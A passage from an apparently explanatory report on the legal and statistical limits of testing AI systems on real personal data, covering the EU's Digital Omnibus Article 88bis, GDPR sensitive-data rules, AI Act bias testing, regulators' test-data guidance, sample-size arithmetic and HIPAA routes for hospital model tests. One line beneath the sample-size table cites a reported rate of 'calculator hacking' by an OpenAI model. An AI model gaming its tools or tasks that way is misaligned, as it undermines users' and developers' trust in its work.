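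Opinion 28/2024 gives limited guidance on testing because the EDPB concentrated on developing and deploying models and left aside both the compatibility test and special categories of data. It does note that if a developer has used personal data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase the dataset or, in some cases, the model itself. A firm that unlawfully tuned its assistant on user chats could therefore have to erase the assistant, whereas a firm that only evaluated it on them would lose just the test set.

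### How Article 88c became Article 88bis

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a reform of EU digital law. It would add an Article 88c to the GDPR, confirming that organisations can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The article came with safeguards that included data minimisation, greater transparency and an unconditional right to object, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), an analysis by a privacy practitioner.

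In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, saw no need for the article, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. In March, Latvia objected that such provisions threatened the GDPR's neutrality between technologies, in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). By 15 April the member states had explicitly opposed the article in their second compromise text, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

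The article was removed after about five months and was still missing in early June. Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that this removal, together with changes to the rules on sensitive data, left little real simplification for AI. On 11 June the Cypriot presidency, then chairing the negotiations, explained the omission in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). It argued that the proposed safeguards mostly repeated duties already in the GDPR, that an AI-specific rule could prejudge the balancing of interests in individual cases, and that singling out one legal ground would suggest a hierarchy among the six. It instead offered recital 33a, which states that developing or deploying AI may count as a legitimate interest.

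Ireland took over the presidency in July and brought the article back. *KI* (2026), published on 21 September by the Austrian privacy group noyb, described a leaked Irish draft that included it as Article 88bis. The member states approved the article on 21 October as part of their negotiating position (ST 14756/26). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package. Germany was probably not protesting against the AI article, since noyb says Germany had wanted to go further and curb people's rights to information and correction from AI companies. Rudl instead mentions Germany's complaint that the Commission had not assessed the reform's impact, and its disagreements over cookies.

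### The argument over Article 88bis

In noyb's *AI* (2026), the group's founder, Max Schrems, calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that companies' commercial interests would generally prevail over people's rights whenever data is processed in the context of AI, including data from people who were never the company's customers and messages they typed decades ago. The Council added references to Article 21, on the right to object, and Article 24, on the controller's duty to take compliance measures, but noyb points out that both would apply anyway.

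Supporters see the article as a clarification that companies badly need. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, welcomes the Commission's version because it would remove legal uncertainty that has held back AI development in Europe. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US-based research centre, calls the article necessary and says it is subject to safeguards and an unconditional right to object. After the article was dropped in the spring, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that much of the reform had moved into recitals, which can influence how courts interpret a law but are not binding as its articles are.

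According to ztfr.eu, the Commission's version of the article would create no presumption in favour of AI, and a controller would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights. Rudl likewise reports that Article 6 remains the legal basis in the Council's text and that people keep the right to object. If courts read the article this way, noyb's claim that the processing would automatically be lawful goes too far.

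EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* raised the milder worry in March on behalf of European digital-rights groups, and it is harder to dismiss. Regulators and judges may treat an article devoted to AI as a sign that large-scale reuse is normally acceptable, even if its text does not say so. The Cypriot presidency, which was not hostile to AI companies, made a similar point in June. The Council's version also weakens one argument for the reform. The International Center for Law & Economics supported a provision with an unconditional right to object, whereas the ordinary right in Article 21 lets a controller refuse if it has compelling grounds. If noyb is right that the Council's text adds no safeguards, it would protect people less than the Commission's proposal.

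### Whether the reform reaches testing

Article 88bis covers the development and operation of AI systems and models, as KIberblick summarises it, although most of the public argument is about training. Evaluating a model before release is an ordinary part of developing it, and checking a model already in service is part of operating it. Recital 30 of the proposal, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft, supports this reading by listing training, testing and validation as phases in which AI relies on personal data. In *The Digital Omnibus*, Loyens & Loeff also interprets the Commission's article as covering all three.

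The new article would not cover debugging a billing database with customers' records, because the firm is not developing or operating AI. A company that copied 300,000 subscriber records to repair a database, as Digi did, would therefore have to argue its legitimate interest without help from the article, even though it could cite the article if it copied the same records to evaluate a chatbot.

Even for AI, a tester would gain less than the headlines suggest. Companies already rely on legitimate interests for this work, and recital 30 would leave the GDPR's other requirements and principles in place. A supplier that wanted to test an insurance assistant on a furniture retailer's calls would still have to pass the compatibility test, the weakest point of its plan. A firm that could run the same evaluation on invented chats would still fail the necessity test.

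None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. It largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a campaign site that scores them from a pro-privacy standpoint. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported on 6 October, in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, that the Parliament's camps were still far apart.

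Negotiations with the Council can start only once the Parliament has settled its position, in February at the earliest. In March, the EU's heads of government asked for agreement on all the pending simplification packages by the end of 2026, a deadline this package will miss. Until the institutions agree, a company planning a test has to justify it under the current Article 6.

### Why sensitive data need a second permission

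Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits the processing of special categories of data: data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade-union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. The exceptions in Article 9(2) do not include compatibility with the original purpose, performance of a contract or legitimate interests. The compatibility test takes the sensitivity of the data into account, but processing that passes the test still needs an Article 9(2) exception.

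Processing sensitive data requires both a ground under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. The CJEU confirmed this for health data in C-667/21, a 2023 case about a German health insurers' medical service. A test on hospital letters therefore needs a compatible purpose, an Article 6 ground and an Article 9 exception.

Few of the exceptions to the Article 9 ban suit a commercial test. Explicit consent is possible but has all the problems of ordinary consent. Data that people have manifestly made public are exempt, but a message to a help desk is not public. The exceptions for healthcare, substantial public interest, and research or statistics generally depend on EU or national law, or on a contract with a health professional. So a company that calls its evaluation "statistical" may satisfy purpose limitation but still have no law that lifts the ban.

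In the Meta ruling, the CJEU held that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. In C-184/20, an earlier case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, it held that data can be sensitive if they reveal a protected fact indirectly, such as a spouse's name that indicates sexual orientation. A help desk's free-text archive could fall under both rulings. Even one mention of an illness raises the question of whether the ban covers the file, so the company has a strong reason to filter out such passages before it copies anything.

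### Testing for bias under Article 4a

Developers sometimes need sensitive data for the test itself. To find out whether a model treats ethnic minorities worse, somebody has to know which people in the test belong to one. Under Article 4a of the EU AI Act, in force since July 2026, providers of high-risk AI systems (the developers who put them on the market) may exceptionally process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a replaced a narrower rule in Article 10(5). High-risk systems include tools for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits.

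The data must be strictly necessary for that purpose. Article 4a(1), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, then sets six conditions, all of which apply:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would allow the provider to detect and correct the bias effectively.
- Technical limits restrict any reuse of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
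- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, under strict controls that the provider documents.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's processing records explain why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and why other data would not have achieved the aim.

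The article applies in addition to the GDPR, so the provider still needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR. Providers should usually be able to rely on legitimate interests. CERRE argues that the interests of developers and of the people in the data are aligned on bias, and recital 31 of the Digital Omnibus proposal would make the benefit of removing bias a factor in the legitimate-interests balancing test.

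Article 4a covers testing for bias, not every test that involves sensitive data. A hospital checking whether a note-taking model copies drug doses correctly is testing accuracy, so it needs a different exception. A developer does not need Article 4a to test for bias by sex or age, because neither is a special category of data.

The permission in Article 4a very likely applies before a product is released, even though a strict reading of Article 2(8), which excludes testing before release from the Act, might suggest otherwise. Article 4a(1) refers to the Act's requirements for the data on which developers train, validate and test high-risk systems, and most of that work happens before release.

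Paragraph 2 extends the permission to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, and to deployers of high-risk systems. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as an employer that buys a hiring tool. The same six conditions apply, and the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A bank could use paragraph 2 to check whether its chatbot gives worse answers to customers with disabilities. Paragraph 2 does not require anyone to run such a test.

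This extension was the controversial part. According to ztfr.eu, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor feared that a narrow exception would become usable across a very wide range of systems, and that the strict necessity standard might be loosened. The Council moved to restore the strict standard during the negotiations, and the final text contains it in both paragraphs. Supporters of the wider scope argued that bias also occurs outside high-risk systems and that deployers often see it more clearly than developers do. The hiring example below strongly supports the second argument.

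### Checking a hiring tool for ethnic bias

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applications, and a large employer uses it. The employer worries that the tool ranks applicants from ethnic minorities too low.

The employer should begin with invented applications, because the first condition requires it to consider them. Testers can write pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the rankings change. This uses nobody's real data and cleanly tests whether the tool reacts to names, but it only finds the signals that the testers thought to vary. A tool may also mark people down for a foreign school, a postcode, or an employment gap common among recent migrants, and the testers may not know which of these matter or how they combine in real applications. If the employer can explain this in its records, it has a good argument that invented CVs are not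 enough.

It then needs to know the applicants' ethnicity. It could ask them on a voluntary form kept apart from the application. If it guessed from their names instead, it would still be processing data that reveal ethnic origin, and some of its guesses would be wrong.

Suppose 10,000 past applicants answered, of whom 600 belong to a minority. The employer replaces names with random codes, stores the ethnicity labels in a separate file that two named analysts can open, and compares shortlisting rates. Suppose the tool shortlisted 1,880 of the 9,400 other applicants (20 per cent) but only 78 of the 600 (13 per cent). Differences in qualifications might explain the gap, so the analysts should also compare applicants whom recruiters had rated alike, keeping in mind that the recruiters may have been biased too.

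The software company can change the model, but the employer holds the applications. If only the company could run the test, the employer would have to send it the ethnicity labels, which the fourth condition appears to forbid. Paragraph 2 gives deployers their own permission, so the employer can run the test itself and send the company only the two percentages and a description of the problem. It is less certain whether the employer may use a cloud provider for the analysis. Under the GDPR a processor is not a "third party", but Article 4a refers to "other parties" and does not define them. The employer can avoid this question by running the test on its own machines.

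The deletion rule is the most awkward in practice. The employer must delete the labels once the company has corrected the ranking, so it should treat the rerun that confirms the correction as part of the same test and delete them afterwards. When the company releases a new version next year, the employer can't reuse the old file. It has to ask a new set of applicants for their ethnicity and justify the test again. This protects applicants from a permanent register of their ethnicity, but it also means the company can compare two versions of the tool on the same labelled people only if it tests them at the same time.

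### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

Article 4a covers sensitive data that a developer uses deliberately. The Digital Omnibus also addresses sensitive data that end up in a dataset unintentionally. For these, the Commission proposed a new exception for developing and operating AI, Article 9(2)(k), with conditions in a new Article 9(5). The developer would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data, remove any it found, and, where removal would take disproportionate effort, protect the data from appearing in outputs or reaching anyone else.

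The Council kept the exception but tightened it. According to ztfr.eu, it would cover only sensitive data that remain incidentally and residually. A developer could skip deletion only where it was impossible or manifestly disproportionate. The developer would also have to check regularly that its safeguards worked and document them throughout the system's life. White confirms that the October position still includes an exception of this kind for AI training in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

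Recital 33 in the June draft mentions testing sets alongside training and validation sets, so the exception could help a firm that filtered its help-desk chats but missed a few mentions of illness. However, the firm could rarely argue convincingly that removing them from a test copy would take "disproportionate effort", because it would only have to delete some text from a file.

Two limits would keep many realistic tests outside the exception. First, the exception would not apply where the sensitive data are necessary for the purpose, so a developer testing how a chatbot answers people who describe suicidal thoughts could not treat those conversations as incidental. Second, the June recital excludes sensitive data that people provide directly to an AI system while it is in use. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes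 the May version as excluding data collected through prompts. A company that replays its chatbot's old conversations is using such data, though it could argue that the exclusion covers only the live service. If that argument fails, the company would need its users' explicit consent or another exception, even if the reform passes in the form the Council wants.

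## How much real data a test needs

The Norwegian Confederation of Sport used real records to test ways of moving a database from its own server to the cloud. An error left the personal data of 3.2 million people, more than half the country's population, at a public internet address for 87 days. Of those people, 486,447 were children aged 3 to 17. Norway applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, and its data-protection authority fined the confederation NOK 1.25 million (EUR 125,000) on 11 May 2021, according to SCC Online's *Norway*.

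The EDPB's *Norwegian DPA* (2021), a republished press release, gives the authority's reasons. The authority found that the confederation had started the test without an adequate risk assessment or specific security measures, and that the confederation had no legal ground for testing on these data. The test would therefore have been unlawful even if nobody had left the database exposed.

Every legal ground in Article 6(1) except consent requires the processing to be necessary for something. The authority held that processing is not necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the purpose, and it found that synthetic data, or at least far fewer real records, would have been enough here. The UK regulator, the ICO, applies the same reasoning to AI cameras that detect falls in care-home bedrooms. Its *Previously asked questions* states that a home has no lawful basis for the cameras if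 it could reasonably monitor its residents by less intrusive means.

The Norwegian finding is convincing for this kind of test. A team moving a database needs to know whether every table arrives, whether dates and accented letters survive, and whether each member is still linked to the right club. None of this depends on who the members are. Even a test of how the new system handles 3.2 million records could use invented ones. Real records would help mainly because a database filled in by hand over many years contains mistakes nobody would think to invent, such as a club's name in the surname field, but a modest sample would reveal the common ones. The team could find the rest by comparing the old and new databases after the final move.

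The confederation apparently didn't make this argument. It accepted the authority's account of events and objected only to the size of the fine. The authority had proposed EUR 250,000 but halved it after learning more about the confederation's finances.

Testing on real records can also harm people without any leak, because the system may act on those records. IMY (2014), the Swedish regulator, investigated the railway company SJ after its system tests led to a credit check on a real person, who also received tickets and invoices several times. SJ said it ran its tests separately from its live environment. Out-Law, a legal news service, describes a British hospital that tested its letter system on live patient data and wrongly told the parents of a girl at boarding school that she had been in a road accident.

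### The EDPS's order of preference

The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS, had set out an order of preference for test data in 2018, in guidelines on how EU institutions should manage their IT. Paragraphs 80 to 82 start from the position that testers should avoid real personal data. They then lead an institution through three options:

1. It should use artificially created data where possible.
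2. It may instead use data derived from real records, if these keep the structure of the originals but contain no actual personal data.
3. It may use real data only where a "thorough and cautious analysis" shows that generated data cannot give enough assurance that the test is valid. It must then document a decision that specifies which real data it will use, limits them as far as possible and sets out extra safeguards.

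Paragraph 81 mentions artificial and derived data together without ranking them. Artificial data are still safer if both would work, because a careless conversion can leave traces of real people in derived data.

The guidelines set even stricter limits on real data in two situations common in AI testing. Outside contractors should generally receive no real personal data for tests. Engineers who need real data to find a bug should first get the controller's authorisation, and the institution should record both the authorisation and what the engineers did.

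The EDPS text is stricter than current law in two respects. Paragraph 80 rejects testing on real data partly because an institution cannot use data for purposes other than those it collected them for, but the CJEU later accepted in *Digi* that testing can be compatible with the original purpose. Paragraph 82 allows special categories of data in tests only with explicit consent, whereas Article 4a of the AI Act now permits some bias testing on such data without that consent.

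*Digi* doesn't weaken the rest of the guidelines, because the CJEU never considered whether Digi could have repaired its database with invented subscribers. A company that relies on *Digi* to show that its test is compatible still has to explain why it needs real records.

The supervisor returned to the subject in its guidance on the risks of AI systems in EU institutions (EDPS, 2025). According to Mondaq's *EDPS issues comprehensive AI risk management guidance for EU institutions*, the guidance asks institutions to ensure statistical validity and to avoid collecting personal data indiscriminately. These aims conflict when a larger sample would give a more reliable answer.

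### What national regulators advise

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, follows the EDPS most closely. Its *Personal Data Breaches* quotes the EDPS's paragraphs 80 to 82 in full in advice for controllers generally. Under this advice, developers should avoid personal data in any testing environment where possible, and where real data are strictly necessary, the controller should document an analysis of necessity and proportionality. France's regulator, the CNIL, likewise tells developers in its data security guide to test on fictitious or anonymised data.

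When the Danish regulator, Datatilsynet, inspects software suppliers, it uses a questionnaire, *Oplysningsskema vedrørende anvendelse af personoplysninger til testformål*, to ask why they use personal data instead of, for example, fictitious data, and at which stages of testing. For each system, it also asks how many people are in the test data, whether any of the data are sensitive and how many employees have access. A supplier that copied a client's whole database for convenience would have trouble answering these questions.

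The Dutch regulator also encourages fictitious data, as it told the interior ministry in *Testcode en testdata van de operatie Basisregistratie Persoonsgegevens* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2018). The ministry was about to publish test files from a project on the national population register. The files contained invented names and citizen numbers, but a small check found that some of the numbers belonged to real people with other names. The regulator saw no harm in these matches, since anyone can write out a list of all possible numbers. It opposed publishing the numbers of programmers who had typed in their own, and advised the ministry to remove them or let the programmers object. Coincidental matches would matter more in a system that sends letters or runs credit checks, so testers should choose invented phone numbers and addresses that cannot reach anyone.

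Dutch practitioners disagree about whether the regulator forbids testing with real data. *Testen met persoonsgegevens* (Dijkstra, van de Werken and Wind, 2020), a guide for public bodies, treats it as forbidden unless an organisation can show it has no alternative. Jan Jongenelen, an information-security adviser at the Dutch benefits agency UWV, reports in the IT magazine Computable that the regulator advises against it but allows it if the test has its own legal ground. He argues that no separate ground should be needed, because an agency that tests whether it calculates benefits correctly is still serving the purpose for which it holds the data. Digi made a similar argument about its purpose without success. More convincingly, Jongenelen says that a test of benefit calculations needs much of the variety found in real cases, while a security test can use a file on a fictional person.

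Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, is more permissive about testing with live data than the Ministry of Justice is. The ICO's *Processing data in the Sandbox* allows companies in its supervised testing scheme to use live or dummy data if they comply with the law, but notes that dummy data may be preferable because they pose no risk to the people concerned. The Ministry of Justice's *Using Live Data for Testing purposes* prohibits live personal data by default and allows exceptions only when three senior officials have approved a business case. The ministry wants test data to resemble operational data as closely as possible, but it points out that this does not mean testers need operational data.

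The regulators broadly agree that a tester should consider invented data first, and none of them bans real data outright. But most of their advice is about ordinary software, where invented records usually work well. A bank can't use invented chats to find out how often its assistant misunderstands real customers, because that depends on what real customers write and how often they write it. The bank therefore has a good case for using some real chats, and must then decide how many.

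### How many cases reveal a rare fault

Suppose an assistant fails in a proportion *p* of cases, and the team tests it on *n* cases drawn at random. The chance that one case passes is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault affects a proportion *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, this must fall to 0.05. When *p* is small, that takes about 3/*p* cases, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A test therefore needs about 3,000 cases to have that chance of finding a fault that affects one case in 1,000, and about 100,000 for a fault that affects 0.003 per cent.

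The same formula helps a team interpret a test with no failures. If 3,000 random cases produce none, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000, but it can't conclude that the assistant never fails.

Finding a fault takes far fewer cases than measuring how common it is. If a test produces *k* failures, chance typically shifts that count by about the square root of *k*. With 25 failures, the typical error is 5, or 20 per cent. A team therefore needs roughly 25/*p* cases, where *p* is the failure rate, for its estimate of that rate to be within about 20 per cent about two times in three. To be that close 95 per cent of the time, the team would need nearly 100 failures, and so about four times as many cases.

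| True failure rate | Cases for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Cases for about 25 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25,000 |
| 35 in 100,000 | 8,600 | 71,000 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 830,000 |

The third row shows the rate OpenAI reported for calculator hacking, which helps explain why the company's replays used so many conversations.

These figures also support the Norwegian authority. A random sample of 3,000 members, less than 0.1 per cent of the database, would very probably have exposed any error that affected one record in 1,000. The confederation would have needed all 3.2 million records only if it was looking for errors that affected about one record in a million.

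### When the formulas mislead

The formulas assume that the cases are independent. If 300 customers wrote 3,000 messages, those messages contain less information than 3,000 messages from different people, because each customer's habits and problems recur. A team can fix this by taking one message from each customer, but to keep 3,000 messages it would have to copy the words of ten times as many people.

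These figures also hold only if the team recognises every failure. Suppose a model grades the chats and wrongly flags one good answer in 100. In 3,000 chats with a true failure rate of one in 1,000, it will flag about 30 good answers along with the three bad ones, and somebody will have to read all 33 to find the real failures. If the grader also misses a fifth of real failures, the team needs about 3,750 chats instead of 3,000 for the same chance of catching one. A more accurate grader therefore reduces both the number of chats the team must copy and the number its staff must read.

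Finally, the formulas give a sample size for any failure rate, however trivial the failure. A telecoms firm could cite the last row of the table to justify copying 100,000 chats, but it would also have to explain why a fault that affects three chats in 100,000 matters. It could do so if the assistant sometimes told customers to disconnect a phone line that a medical alarm depends on, but not if the fault were a misplaced comma.

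Even then, the firm may not need a random sample. To learn whether the assistant can make this mistake, its testers can invent several hundred chats about medical alarms, which will probably provoke the mistake sooner than 100,000 chats that are mostly about bills. The firm needs large numbers of ordinary conversations only to measure how often the mistake happens in ordinary use. Invented chats can miss unexpected ways of provoking the mistake, so a firm might still use some real ones, but it should be able to explain what they add.

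### Getting the same answer from fewer people

A team that compares two versions of an assistant can use much less data by testing both on the same chats. Suppose the current version fails on 12 per cent of chats and the team hopes the new one fails on 10 per cent. With a separate random sample for each version, the team would need about 3,800 chats per version, or 7,600 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

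A company that runs both versions on the same chats can focus on those where the results differ. If the new version corrects 4 per cent of the chats and spoils another 2 per cent, about 1,200 chats are enough, because both versions are tested on equally difficult chats. The test is just as realistic as one that gives each version separate chats, and it uses the words of 6,400 fewer customers.

Sampling in stages can also reduce the amount of real data a firm copies. If the firm will reject any assistant that fails on more than 5 per cent of chats, and 60 of the first 300 fail, it has no reason to copy more chats. The firm has to fix the stages and the stopping rule in advance, because a team that checks the results after every batch and stops as soon as they look good will approve too many bad versions.

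### Small groups

An average can hide a fault that mostly affects one group of users. Suppose 2 per cent of a bank's customers belong to a minority, and the bank wants a 95 per cent chance of finding any fault that affects one in 1,000 of them. It needs 3,000 chats from members of that group. If the bank doesn't know which customers belong to the group, it has to draw 150,000 chats at random, including 147,000 from other people. It could then find the fault but not learn that it mainly affects the minority, because it can't tell which chats are theirs.

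If the bank knows who belongs to the group, it needs only the 3,000 chats, plus a similar number from other customers for comparison. But a label that records ethnicity, religion or disability is itself sensitive data. The bank would have to choose between copying many chats without labels and copying far fewer with labels that expose people more. Article 4a of the AI Act allows the second option under strict conditions. The smaller labelled sample is usually better for the people in the data if customers volunteered the labels and the bank stores them separately, because most customers' chats stay out of the test.

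Substitutes for the label can still reveal sensitive information. A bank could select chats in which the customer used a screen reader instead of asking about disability, but screen-reader use reveals much the same thing. The language a customer selected in the app reveals less, but it may still suggest ethnic origin, and it misses everyone in the group who writes in the majority language.

The sample needed grows quickly when groups overlap. If one in ten members of the minority is over 75, those customers make up 0.2 per cent of the total, and a random sample would need 1.5 million chats to include 3,000 of theirs. Many companies don't have that much data. A firm with 100,000 customers has only 200 such customers, so if it tested one chat from each of them and found no failures, it could only say that the failure rate was probably below 1.5 per cent.

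Tests for common outcomes need far smaller samples. In the earlier hiring example, 600 minority applicants were enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap in shortlisting rates. An employer needs thousands of labelled people only if it is looking for something rare.

### What a written justification should contain

The GDPR requires controllers to be able to show that they comply, so a team should write down its reasons for using real data before it copies any. If the test is likely to pose a high risk to people, the team also needs a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks and how to reduce them. The assessment has to explain whether the test is proportionate and why no less intrusive method would do. Cecile Schut, a director at the Dutch regulator, said in an online session reported by Computable that organisations often forget these rules cover AI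 pilots.

Dijkstra and colleagues provide a useful list of practical details for the decision, including when, where and on which parts of the system the test will run, who will carry it out and how the organisation will log it. Combined with the EDPS's analysis and the arithmetic of samples, this suggests that a justification should cover:

- the question the test must answer and the decision that depends on it;
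- which invented or derived data the team tried or considered, and what these could not reveal;
- the failure rate that matters, the precision the decision requires and the sample size that follows;
- how the team will draw the sample, which fields it will leave out, and whether sensitive data are likely to remain;
- who will have access, where and for how long, and which extra safeguards apply;
- what will happen to the copy, the results and the test report afterwards.

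Cost is a contentious reason for using real data. Dijkstra and colleagues would let an organisation consider real data if the alternatives would roughly double the cost of testing. The GDPR mentions the cost of implementation in its rules on security and on data protection by design, but not in the necessity requirement of Article 6. A firm could reasonably argue that an alternative is too expensive to be realistic, but the doubling threshold is a rule of thumb with no support in the GDPR's text. The Norwegian authority did not ask what synthetic data would have cost before recommending it.

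Firms will find the sample size the easiest part of a test to get wrong. Suppose a telecoms firm's current assistant gives wrong billing advice in 2 per cent of chats, and the firm will release a new one only if it can show that its rate is below 3 per cent. The firm first proposes to copy 5,000 old chats. If the new assistant is as good as the current one, it will fail on about 100 of them, which puts the true rate between about 1.6 and 2.4 per cent. With 500 chats and 10 failures, the range would be about 1 to 3.7 per cent, too wide to show that the rate is below 3 per cent. With 1,250 chats and 25 failures, it would be about 1.3 to 2.9 per cent, which is just narrow enough.

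The firm can therefore justify starting with 1,250 chats, but would struggle to justify using all 5,000 at once. If the new assistant fails on 31 of the 1,250, the range extends to about 3.5 per cent and the question remains open. The firm should decide in advance how many more chats it would draw in that case, and allow for having looked at the results twice when it calculates the range.

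## Patient records and consumer data in the United States

HIPAA sets the rules on test copies for hospitals, insurers and their contractors. It forbids any use of protected health information (PHI) that its rules do not specifically permit, so a developer who wants to test on PHI has to find a permission that fits. It has no compatibility test or list of legal grounds like the GDPR's.

Suppose a hospital has bought a vendor's model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. The model uses vital signs and blood tests to alert staff to patients at risk. Before switching it on, the hospital wants to run it on the records of last year's 20,000 admissions to see how many cases it would have caught in time.

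A hospital has good reason to test a supplier's AI model on its own patient records. In 2021 Wong and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that they had tested a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it raised alerts on 18 per cent of all patients. Epic had reported accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the model scored 0.63 at Michigan. The hospital could not have obtained that figure by testing the model on invented patients.

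### Testing as health care operations

Section 164.506 of the HIPAA rules lets a hospital use protected health information (PHI) for treatment, payment and its own health care operations without asking patients. Adam Greene, a lawyer and former HHS regulator, explains in Davis Wright Tremaine's *More Data Please!* (2020) that running a model over old records is not treatment, because treatment means care for a particular patient.

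Health care operations are a much better fit. eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* includes quality assessment and improvement, outcomes evaluation and patient safety activities in the term, if these relate to the functions that make the organisation a healthcare provider. Checking a sepsis alarm plainly relates to those functions, but Greene doubts that using AI to raise sales in the hospital's gift shop would.

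Patients have little say in this. They can ask the hospital to restrict how it uses their records, but the hospital can usually refuse. Its privacy notice must mention health care operations but need not mention this test. A European customer whose telecoms provider relies on legitimate interests can at least object.

If a model scores 20,000 records and staff see only the totals, a developer might argue that nobody has used the records and the test needs no permission. The argument relies on HHS's 2000 commentary on the Privacy Rule, which said that "use" meant using what a computer produces, not the processing inside it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the argument reasonable but risky. The commentary is not binding, and HHS has since treated ransomware that encrypts records as disclosing them. The argument fails once a clinician opens the missed cases to see what went wrong,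 and that review is often the most useful part of the test.

### When a test becomes research

The hospital cannot rely on HIPAA's permission for health care operations if the test's main aim is knowledge that applies beyond its own patients. HIPAA defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and quality studies count as operations only if obtaining such knowledge is not their primary purpose.

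The definition of research does not contain the word "primary", so a study with two aims could seem to meet both definitions. HHS resolves the overlap by asking which purpose is primary. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *HIPAA Definitions*, a hospital system's own guidance, includes the same test in its version of the research definition.

In the sepsis example, "Should we switch this model on in our wards?" is an operations question, and "Do models of this kind work in community hospitals?" is a research question. A hospital could answer both with the same records and code, and get the same result, but it would need different permissions for each.

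A plan to publish is strong evidence of a research purpose, though an unpublished study can also be research. Measuring performance does not by itself make a project research. According to For The Record, a trade magazine, HHS has said that quality improvement limited to delivering care and measuring providers' performance is not research under the separate federal rules on human subjects, which use the same definition of research.

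A hospital's purpose can also change if, for example, the model misses two-thirds of cases, as Epic's did at Michigan, and staff want to warn other hospitals. HHS advises organisations to document such a change, and they should follow the research rules from then on.

### Research with or without the patient's permission

A researcher can ask each patient to sign an authorisation under section 164.508. It need not expire, according to HHS, and it can cover future studies if it describes them well enough for patients to expect them. This works in a clinical trial, where researchers meet the participants anyway, but it works as badly for last year's records as consent does under the GDPR. Patients who died of sepsis could not sign, so the test would leave out the cases where an early alarm mattered most.

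Section 164.512(i) therefore allows a waiver. An institutional review board, which is a committee that reviews research on people, or a similar privacy board can approve one if it finds that:

- the study poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy, given adequate plans to protect identifiers and destroy them at the earliest opportunity, and written assurances against improper reuse;
- the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver;
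- they could not practicably do it without PHI.

The researchers can easily show that they need a waiver, because there are many patients and some have died. Showing that they need PHI is harder, because the board should ask why data that doesn't identify patients would not be enough. The researchers may review records beforehand to plan the study, for example to count the sepsis cases, as long as they take no PHI out of the hospital.

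A limited data set under section 164.514(e) will often be enough. The hospital removes names, street addresses, record numbers and other direct identifiers, but may leave in exact dates, towns and ZIP codes. No board has to approve the disclosure. The recipient signs a data use agreement that limits who may use the data and for what, requires safeguards, binds subcontractors and forbids any attempt to identify or contact patients. The data remain PHI, and the recipient may use them only for research, public health or health care operations.

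If the hospital de-identifies the records under section 164.514(a) and (b), HIPAA no longer applies to them, whatever the purpose of the test.

The choice of route also affects whether patients can find out about the test. A patient can ask a hospital for a list of certain disclosures of their record over the past six years. The hospital must include disclosures made under a waiver, although it may give a general list of studies when 50 or more records are involved. It can omit disclosures made by the other routes.

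| Route | HIPAA section | What the hospital needs | Exact dates | On the patient's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care operations | 164.501, 164.506 | A purpose of its own, and a contract with any vendor | Yes | No |
| Research with authorisation | 164.508 | Each patient's signature | Yes | No |
| Research with a waiver | 164.512(i) | A board's approval | Yes, if necessary | Yes |
| Limited data set | 164.514(e) | A data use agreement | Yes | No |
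| De-identified data | 164.514(a)–(b) | Safe Harbor or an expert's finding | Year only under Safe Harbor | No |

### When the vendor benefits

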